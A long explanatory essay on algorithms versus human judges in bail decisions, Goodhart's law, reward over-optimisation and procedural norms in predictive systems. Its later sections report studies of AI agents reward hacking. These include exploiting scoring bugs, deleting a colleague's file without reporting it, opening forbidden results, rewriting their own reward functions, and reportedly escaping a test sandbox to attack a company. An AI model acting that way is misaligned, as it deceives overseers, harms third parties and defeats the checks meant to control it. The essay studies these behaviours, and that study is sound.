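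The review describes plenty of other evidence that judges are noisy and biased. Asylum judges reach very different decisions even when courts assign cases at random. The order of rulings in some courts suggests that judges occasionally expect decisions to balance out, like a gambler who thinks red is due. In experiments, irrelevant numbers and the way a case is presented also sway judges. But some differences between judges are disagreements about values. A lenient judge may think it is worse to jail someone needlessly than to release someone who misses court.

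### Telling a mistake from a preference

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) works out when data can show that a decision maker has made a mistake. Data can never show this without further assumptions. If a judge may care about any characteristic of a defendant for its own sake, some set of values would always justify the judge's choices. The same is true if we assume nothing about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

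The researcher must therefore assume that some characteristics matter to the judge only as evidence of risk, and must find an upper limit on the share of jailed defendants who would have missed court if released. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the researcher can get this limit from the records of more lenient judges. For example, suppose a judge releases defendants with three earlier missed court dates, and half of them miss court again. The judge also jails defendants of the same race with no missed dates, at most 30% of whom would have missed court. If missed dates matter to the judge only as evidence of risk, neither values nor private information can justify both choices.

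By this test, Rambachan found that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic mistakes about the risk of failing to appear. The figure is a minimum because passing the test doesn't show that a judge made no such mistakes. Courthouse News misreported it as a 20% gain in accuracy. The judges who made these mistakes distinguished too little between defendants at very low risk and those at very high risk. The conclusion depends on which characteristics the researcher assumes a judge cares about only as evidence of risk, so Rambachan tried several versions of that assumption.

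Rambachan also simulated replacing these judges' decisions with an algorithm's. The simulation scored decisions by a weighted average of two rates, missed court dates among released defendants and detention before trial, under the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes. If the algorithm took over only the extreme cases in which the judges made mistakes, the results were never worse and up to 20% better. If it took over all their decisions, the results ranged from better to as much as 25% worse, depending on how much weight detention received. Kleinberg and colleagues viewed full automation more favourably, partly because they pooled data across judges. Rambachan points out that drawing conclusions about judges' mistakes from pooled data requires assuming that all the judges have the same preferences and equally useful private information.

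### Judges who beat the algorithm

In most courts that use a risk score, the judge sees it and can overrule it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared the rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Judges therefore do worse on this measure if they overrule the algorithm for the wrong people, but not if they are only more lenient than it is.

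Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overruled recommendations at random. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered 62 judges, so the successful group has only about six people, and details about them are suggestive at best.

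The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict it better. They also became harsher after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did, and mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail as less important.

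In this study, as in the New York one, a judge with an unusual aim could look unskilled. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent crimes, or weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. Those checks make it unlikely that most of the weaker judges were accepting more missed court dates to prevent worse crimes, but they can't show whether a judge was trying to protect a defendant's children.

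### The judge's own interests

A risk score leaves out some aims that matter more to the judge than to the public, such as avoiding visible mistakes. Everyone can see the judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see it when a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. This gives judges a reason to be stricter than the public interest requires.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of this in Kentucky, where judges already received a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant. In the months before June 2011, about 90% of cases had a low or moderate level, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of these. A new law then recommended no money bail for both levels. The forecasts stayed the same, so any effect of the recommendation must have come from something other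 than a change in the forecasts.

Albright compared defendants just below the cutoff for high risk, who now got the recommendation, with those just above it, who didn't. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had been doing in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for that, the recommendation alone increased decisions not to set money bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff. Such decisions also became about 15 percentage points more common for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges can't have learned much about them from the risk level. Albright attributes the effect to judges sharing the blame if something goes wrong after they follow official advice. The data fit this account but don't measure blame directly.

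This finding weakens another check by Kleinberg and colleagues. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, judges who received risk-based guidelines changed their decisions to follow them more closely. Kleinberg and colleagues reasoned that judges who were already choosing well would have ignored the advice, so the change suggested earlier mistakes. But if advice also protects judges from blame, they may follow it without learning anything about the defendant.

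Judges facing re-election show the same concern for appearances. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual behaviour, and misconduct hardly changed. So a payoff that the algorithm's objective omits, such as re-election, can explain a judge's choices without justifying them.

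### Two trials of a risk score

Randomised trials have measured how receiving a risk score affects judges' decisions. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the court gave the PSA to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that providing the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

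A second trial in four Utah counties produced a different pattern, which Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe.

| Share of defendants released without cash bail | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the analysis | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judges who didn't see the score | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Judges who saw the score | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| If judges had always followed the score | about 64% | about 65% |

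The Wisconsin judges were more lenient than the recommendations, while the Utah judges were far stricter. Seeing the score made the Utah judges about five percentage points more lenient, but they still set bail for most of the people for whom the recommendation was no bail. They decided from written files without a hearing, so they can't have been reacting to a defendant's manner in court.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the Wisconsin data further. Seeing the score did not significantly change how often judges set bail for people who would have behaved well, or how often they released people who then misbehaved. Judges agreed with the recommendation only 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, so even excellent advice could not have improved results much.

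Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the score without a judge would lead the county to set cash bail needlessly more often. For missed court dates, the judges' decisions were better if a needless bail order is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date, and for violent crime if it is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. At lower ratios, it was unclear from the data which was better. Llama 3, an older language model given the same facts as the PSA, would also have set cash bail needlessly more often than the judges.

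The two studies made different comparisons, so this result does not necessarily contradict the New York one. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, so only the choice of whom to release differed. In Wisconsin, following the recommendations would have meant cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges working alone imposed it on about 25%. A rule that imposes bail that much more often will usually also impose it needlessly more often, even if it ranks defendants' risk more accurately. The trial is therefore good evidence against following the county's formula, but weak evidence that the judges were better at identifying risky defendants. The analysis also covers only about 40% of the enrolled cases, and the PSA is a much simpler tool than the New York model.

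In the Utah paper, Imai and colleagues point out that the score predicts what defendants will do without bail, but not whether bail would prevent a crime, provoke one or make no difference. They note that many medical forecasts likewise leave out the effect of treatment. A judge who can sense how bail would affect a defendant could make better decisions even with worse forecasts of risk, though neither trial has shown that judges have this ability.

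### What bail law lets judges consider

So far, any decent aim has counted as a possible defence of a judge's choices, but the law limits which aims judges may pursue. In New York, judges were supposed to consider only the risk of flight. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct, and they may not hold a refusal to admit guilt against a defendant. Other places let judges consider more. In Wisconsin, they must consider both missed court dates and new crimes, along with factors such as the defendant's ties to the community.

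A New York judge who jailed B rather than A to prevent violence would therefore have served public safety by breaking a legal norm. A judge who shows mercy may also do good by breaking one. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, judges may consider a defendant's family or job only as far as it helps to predict risk. A judge who releases a single parent for the children's sake may do more good than the algorithm would, but for a reason the law excludes. Many people would want the children to count, which is an argument for changing the law. Designers could then add the children's interests to the algorithm's objective too. If each judge adds private aims instead, a defendant's release depends on which judge hears the case.

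The general harm of jail is a different matter, because the law already takes it into account by treating release as the normal course. That affects how high the risk must be before a judge detains anyone. It gives no judge a reason to pass over a riskier defendant and jail a safer one. (Whether a court may jail people because of a forecast at all is a separate question.)

Sentencing leaves much more room than bail for a judge who predicts badly to decide well. A judge choosing a punishment is supposed to consider retribution, deterrence and remorse, which a forecast of reoffending doesn't measure. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because its aims are narrow, and they warn against drawing the same conclusions about sentencing. But wider discretion also has dangers. In Virginia, where an algorithm advised judges on which offenders could avoid prison, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report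 that judges departed from the advice in favour of people with certain ages, marital statuses and jobs, and gave Black offenders longer sentences than the advice implied.

### When to rely on the judge

Discretion improves decisions when a judge knows something relevant that the algorithm doesn't, may lawfully use it, and gives it about the same weight in every case. Knowing that a defendant has an untreated addiction can meet all three conditions, especially if the judge can order treatment, while knowing about a frightening crime by somebody else meets none of them. Evidence from bail decisions suggests that most judges add more noise than information when they overrule a good risk score, but that a few do better than the score.

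A court can't easily tell in advance which judges those are. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges had about the same experience, politics and demographics as the others, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could instead track how each judge's overrides turn out, but it would need many cases per judge and a way to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

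It may be easier to limit discretion by type of case. In New York, judges made their clearest mistakes with defendants at the extremes of risk, and Rambachan found that an algorithm could decide those cases without making results worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Wisconsin score was worth showing to judges only when it was high for both missed court dates and new crimes and included a warning of violence. Showing it only in those cases would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by just one percentage point.

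## Does stronger optimisation make a flawed objective more harmful?

A risk score gives a judge a forecast to use in making a decision, whereas an AI agent searches possible actions for the one that best meets its objective. In the dosing example, a flawed objective did the same amount of harm however accurate the AI was. But when an AI searches for actions, greater capability can increase the harm, because a more thorough search is more likely to find actions that score well on the objective without serving the true goal.

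The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people rely on them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, citations may be a fair guide to good science until universities use them in hiring and scientists start chasing them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four reasons a measure can fail this way. It may contain random error, it may stop tracking the goal in extreme cases, it may be correlated with the goal without causing it, or somebody may game it.

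Developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which gives an agent a numerical reward and makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified if it ranks outcomes differently from what the developers want. Over-optimisation means pursuing such a reward so far that the true goal suffers. Reward hacking can mean the same thing, but in many tests it means any trick that earns a good score without doing the task.

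### The best of many options

Suppose a system scores many options and picks the one with the highest score, and each score is the option's true value plus an independent error. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the share of the apparent gain that is real is

v / (v + e),

where v is the variance of the true values and e the variance of the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this result. When the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. An option that scores 4 points above average will on average be worth 2 points more than average. The buyer will be disappointed, but searching more options still helps.

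The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. As a crude example, suppose a score is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000. The remaining option exploits a bug that adds a huge bonus to its score, and the size of that bonus varies far more than the true values do. In the table, true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a random choice is worth 0 on average.

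| Options searched | True value of the choice, normal errors (e = 1) | True value of the choice, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The score with the bug is the better guide for choosing among 100 options. But among 10,000 options, the bug will add a bonus to the scores of about ten, and the system will pick the one with the largest bonus. On average, that option is worth no more than one chosen at random.

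*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a similar result for errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. If true value has an upper limit, the true value of the selected options first rises as the system becomes more selective, then falls back to that of a random choice. By the paper's rough rule, even a measure that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal shouldn't be used to select fewer than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if the true values have heavier tails than the errors, the measure becomes more reliable at the top, because the highest scores then mostly belong to exceptional options.

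Errors may also be related to the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to this case. With normal distributions and a covariance of c between true value and error, the real share of the gain becomes

(v + c) / (v + e + 2c).

If v is 1, e is 4 and c is −1.5, the share is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that v is larger than e, and under that assumption more search always helps. They also give an example with heavy-tailed errors that are largest for the worst options. In this example, more search drives the true value down to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random. The value falls faster there when the tail is lighter, so knowing how heavy the tail is isn't enough to tell how dangerous the search is.

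Errors of this kind can arise when a system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addicted users will become. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' estimate of user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the setting with the highest estimate had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539.

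### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can also do harm when nothing is mismeasured. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. All the features draw on the same limited resources.

Suppose people value two things, a and b, and the total value to them is ln a + ln b. On a social media platform, a might be advertising revenue and b users' well-being. A shared budget limits a + b to at most 10. The system starts at (2, 2) and maximises only a.

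| a | b | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.58 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first the system uses the spare budget, and people benefit. Once it reaches (8, 2), it can increase a only by taking from b. A system that stops at a = 9.5 still leaves people better off than at the start, but one that reaches a = 9.9 leaves them worse off. As b approaches zero, the value falls without limit. Both systems have the same flawed objective and measure a perfectly, and the second is only slightly better at maximising it.

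Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits something people value will eventually make them worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. The first condition is, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. Limited resources and falling marginal value (each extra unit is worth less than the one before) are usually enough to meet it. The second condition is that some omitted feature can fall far enough to do serious damage.

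Each of these matters in the example. If a and b had separate budgets, maximising a would leave b alone. If the value were simply a + b, the system would raise the value from 4 to 10, and taking from b to increase a would not lower the total. If a law kept b from falling below 1, the system would stop at (9, 1), where people are still better off than at the start. The theorem gives a reason to worry about objectives that omit something scarce and unprotected. But it describes where optimisation ends up, and a real system may stop long before then.

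An objective can also fail by rewarding a means to the goal, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows. Suppose finishing a project earns an agent 100 points and takes 100 steps, while planning earns 5 points per step. An agent that keeps finishing projects earns little more than 1 point per step, so the agent with the highest average reward plans forever and never finishes a project.

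### Two experiments from 2022

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do worse under flawed rewards. They trained agents on an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, using nine flawed rewards. As they made the models larger, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

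In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped the car before it joined, which kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but left the stopped car's passengers unable to continue their journey. This would have been hard to predict from the smaller models' behaviour.

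Better information could do harm too. In the pandemic simulation, the flawed reward left out the political downside of restrictions, which the true reward included. When the researchers gave agents better data by raising the testing rate, the agents scored about the same as before on the flawed reward and slightly worse on the true one.

Four of the nine rewards included the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these did harm as models grew. Of the five that used a different or narrower measure, four did harm. This fits the idea that leaving something out is more dangerous than weighting it wrongly, but nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule. Larger models sometimes helped, as in the Atari game, where agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew more skilfully as their models grew and also scored more points by the game's own rules.

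Gao and colleagues studied language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used the judgments of a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those judgments, then optimised a language model to score highly on a proxy. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest, and the other was reinforcement learning.

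With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For the best of n answers, it followed

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d grows as the chosen answers move further from what the model would ordinarily produce (it is the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence). The score peaks at d = α/2β, and by α/β the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

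Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because more search would always help if the errors were like that. Rare, huge errors could explain it, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured other reward models and found no sign of heavy tails. The errors may instead depend on the kind of answer, and be larger for answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

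Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The more capable model therefore did not over-optimise more, though the comparison covered only two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length.

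### Do larger models cheat more?

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results. In the coding tasks of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of 8% by the end of training, while models with 7 to 8 billion had rates of 45% to 50%. But in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less. The lowest rate there was still 11.9%, for a model with 32 billion parameters and an improved reward.

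One possible explanation is that more capable models are better at both ways of getting a reward, doing the task and exploiting the grader. A small model may be unable to do either. A larger one may be able to exploit the grader but not do the task, while a still larger one can do the task, so it has less to gain from the exploit. This is a guess, since the two studies used different tasks and we can't combine their results into one curve.

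*SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents long programming tasks with visible tests, then checked the programs with hidden ones. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models did better on the hidden ones. Even the strongest did somewhat worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. If cheating depends on how hard a task is for the model, a more capable model may cheat less on today's tasks but start cheating again when people give it harder ones.

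*EvilGenie* (2025) tested models on programming problems and found no significant trend in cheating over time across all of them, but Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable.

AI models that cheat can often recognise that users object. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they understood what users wanted. A more accurate picture of users' wishes would not have fixed this, because the models acted against wishes they already understood.

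### Cheating by current agents

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

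| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, so a more capable model need not cheat more. Newer models also cheated less than older ones from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5. But companies also change how they train their models, so the results can't show that capability itself reduces cheating. The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

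Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, hides a file containing the answer among the materials for a task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, the next best model 39% and Grok 78%. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of games but in every task that involved writing a complex report or answering knowledge questions. The instructions didn't explicitly forbid using the file, so some of these cases are less clear-cut than deleting a colleague's work. In one, an Opus model designing a protein failed seven times, found another agent's results, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

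An agent that cheats at a low rate can still cheat often if it has many opportunities. If it cheats at 0.8% of them, independently each time, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day.

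The harm also depends on how much damage each act of cheating does, and greater capability can increase that damage even as cheating becomes rarer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models could cheat in unforeseen ways or try harder to hide it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A weaker system with the same aim could have done no damage outside the test. On Gray Swan's figures, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra would do more harm overall only if its cheating were on average nearly 80 times as damaging.

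Tests built to tempt models may also be a poor guide to ordinary use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) considers this the main uncertainty about reward hacking. In a 2024 experiment it discusses, models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward functions, though nobody had trained them to. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The experiment shows that models can generalise in this way, though ordinary training may never lead them to.

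### Better measures and limited searches

More capability is likely to help when the measure stays reliable for the best-scoring options, when the system can't raise its score by sacrificing something valuable that the objective omits, and when doing the task properly is easier than faking it. Developers can influence all three conditions.

Developers can use greater capability to improve the measure as well as the search. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) develops this into a theory of how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. Hidden tests like those in SpecBench can also improve the measure, but only until developers train on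 them, because the tests then become a target too.

Limiting the search is simpler but gives up some of the benefit. Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping the training early, and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail entirely when errors in the reward have heavy tails, because some models then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original.

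The resource example suggests a third approach, which is to protect what the objective omits. If the system has to leave b at 2, it stops at (8, 2), where the value is 2.77. People can then change the objective. An extra unit of b is now worth about four times as much as an extra unit of a, so they should tell the system to increase b until it reaches (5, 5), where the value peaks at 3.22. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating these two steps leads to the best possible outcome in their model.

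In practice, it is hard to protect features that nobody has thought to list. People need time to notice that one of these features has become scarce, so the system must not change the world faster than they can react. It must also let them change its objective, even though pursuing the new objective will lead to worse results by the old measure.

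## Are there norms that no gain in accuracy can satisfy?

Protecting what an objective omits works best for things a system can leave alone, such as users' well-being. It is harder with norms about how someone makes a decision. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked plane to stop hijackers from using it to kill people in a building. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) explains that under German constitutional law, human dignity bars the state from weighing lives against each other. A more accurate forecast of how many people the plane would kill would not have made the law constitutional. Some common-law courts accept such weighing in emergencies, so which norms are absolute depends partly on the legal system.

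Most procedural norms are less strict than this, and officials can limit them for good reasons, but more accurate predictions don't satisfy them either.

### Reasons, appeals, deeds and mercy

Suppose a benefits office rejects a woman's claim for disability support. If the letter says she can walk 200 metres, she can reply that she did it once, with a stick, and spent the next day in bed. If it gives only a score, she has no stated reason to dispute, even if such scores are usually right. A developer could train a system to write reasons that people find convincing, but those may not be the reasons that produced the decision. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that the quality of a model's legal reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its predicted result matched the court's.

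A right of appeal matters most to the people a system judges wrongly. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that the Netherlands adopted in 2013 to detect welfare fraud. It led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, debts of hundreds of thousands of euros, and eventually the resignation of the prime minister and cabinet. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data that the parents had no way to challenge. A more accurate algorithm would have accused fewer innocent parents, but those it did accuse would still have had no way to challenge the data. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, a system that makes a million decisions would treat 1,000 people wrongly.

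A person may appeal after a decision, often with evidence the system never had, so an appeal can't be one more outcome for the system to predict. If an office used a model to forecast which appeals would succeed and refused to hear the others, it would shut out people whose evidence was new. Much of the value of appeals comes from correcting errors, and that part would shrink as systems improved. People disagree about whether appeals would still have value if a system never erred. Some think that anyone with power over others owes them a hearing regardless.

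The third norm is to treat people according to their own actions rather than those of similar people. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model that predicts accidents. In their example, wealth and neighbourhood are strong predictors, so the state may refuse a careful teenager a licence because of how others on her street drive, even if she passes the driving test. The state could remove neighbourhood from the model, but any forecast about her would still depend on how other people with similar records behaved. Even a certain forecast would penalise her for an accident she hasn't had, whereas a driver who loses a licence for speeding is penalised for something he did.

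An ordinary age limit on driving also judges people by their group, since some 15-year-olds would drive well. But everyone eventually reaches the required age and can plan for it. In the imagined state, families can't plan, and other teenagers bully those who fail. It may therefore be more accurate to say that a burden should depend on a person's own conduct or on a rule whose effects they could foresee. Even this has exceptions, such as quarantine during an epidemic.

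Mercy means letting someone off even though the rule applies to them. For example, an official might cancel a claimant's valid debt because she spent the money on her husband's funeral. A model trained on past cancellations would learn which hardships officials usually excuse. Using it might be fairer than relying on each official's mood, but it would turn mercy into another rule. The model would also have no examples of hardships that nobody had foreseen, and an official's freedom to depart from the rule is most useful in those cases. But that freedom also lets officials be kinder to people who resemble them.

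### Predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimisation" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, when somebody makes a decision about that individual based on the prediction. An example is a college that uses machine learning to predict applicants' first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. A fixed cutoff on test scores doesn't count because it involves no machine learning, and a model that imitates past admissions officers doesn't count because it predicts no future outcome.

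The researchers reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They studied eight that were widely used, had serious consequences and had enough documentation. These systems estimate which defendants will be rearrested or miss court (COMPAS), which children are at risk of maltreatment, and who will do well in a job, drop out of college, repay a loan, attempt suicide, die while insured or need extra medical care (Impact Pro, the tool that predicted patients' costs).

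Wang and colleagues argue that the public accepts predictive systems because developers promise certain benefits, usually accuracy, fairness and efficiency. In their view, an institution exceeds the power people gave it if it uses a system that breaks those promises. Wang and colleagues found evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight cases and argue that technical fixes can't remove them. They conclude that people should presume any new system of this kind to be illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. The presumption is strongest when a government imposes a serious burden on people who can't go elsewhere, as in detention before trial, and much weaker when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

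The evidence is uneven, because the eight cases aren't a random sample and many of the 56 findings (seven flaws assessed in each of eight systems) rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for the life insurance system. Wang and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to developers' secrecy, which is a fair reason to demand more disclosure but doesn't show that the flaws exist.

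Wang and colleagues argue only that these systems don't do what their proponents claim, so a system that did would meet the paper's minimum conditions for legitimacy. They mention that public deliberation may also be necessary, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

### Which flaws would better data cure?

| Flaw | Example from Wang and colleagues | What better data could do |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast ignores what the decision will change | A student likely to leave because she is moving city gets help meant for struggling students | Fix much of it, if the data include trials of the help |
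| The proxy differs from the goal | Rearrest stands in for crime | Fix it where someone can measure the goal |
| The training data come from elsewhere | A bail score in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Fix most of it |
| Lives are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs does nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 | Help, up to an unknown limit |
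| Errors fall unevenly on groups | COMPAS has different false-alarm rates for different races | Shrink the gap |
| People can't challenge the result | The Dutch fraud accusations | Very little |
| People adapt to the score | Applicants fill their CVs with keywords from the job advert | Very little |

Better data could therefore do much to fix the first three flaws, although collecting it would take time and money and might make the product less attractive. Wang and colleagues also cite a sepsis model from Epic that had an AUC of 0.63 in an outside study, after the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The Epic model that Chan and colleagues tested in New York had an AUC of 0.826, so a poor result in one place doesn't mean prediction is impossible everywhere.

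The flaw concerning groups is partly arithmetic. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in group A will reoffend, but only 20 of every 100 in group B. A system flags 50 people in A and 20 in B, and in both groups 60% of those it flags go on to reoffend. It also flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who would not have reoffended, or 40%, and only 8 of the 80 in B, or 10%. If both 60% figures rise to 90%, the false-alarm rates fall to 10% in A and 2.5% in B. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 7.5, but a person who would not reoffend is still four times as likely to be flagged in A as in B. Only perfect prediction would remove the difference while keeping the other two figures equal across the groups.

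Gaming can get worse as prediction improves. One rejected proposal for allocating kidneys in the United States ranked patients by how many years of life a transplant was likely to give them. Critics worried that patients with kidney problems would have less reason to look after their kidneys, because someone whose kidneys failed at a younger age would be more likely to get a transplant. A more accurate score would not have removed that incentive.

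Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, describe a further problem that better data wouldn't solve. Many agencies rank people by need and help those at the top first. In an invented example, two groups have 100 members each. The most urgent category contains nine people from the first group and one from the second, and the next category contains 41 and 49. With 100 places, each group gets 50. With only ten, the first group gets nine and the second gets one, although nobody has treated equally needy people differently. One can reply that this is what putting the neediest first means. Giving each category a fixed share would reduce the gap, but some of the neediest people would miss out, so choosing between the two is a value judgment.

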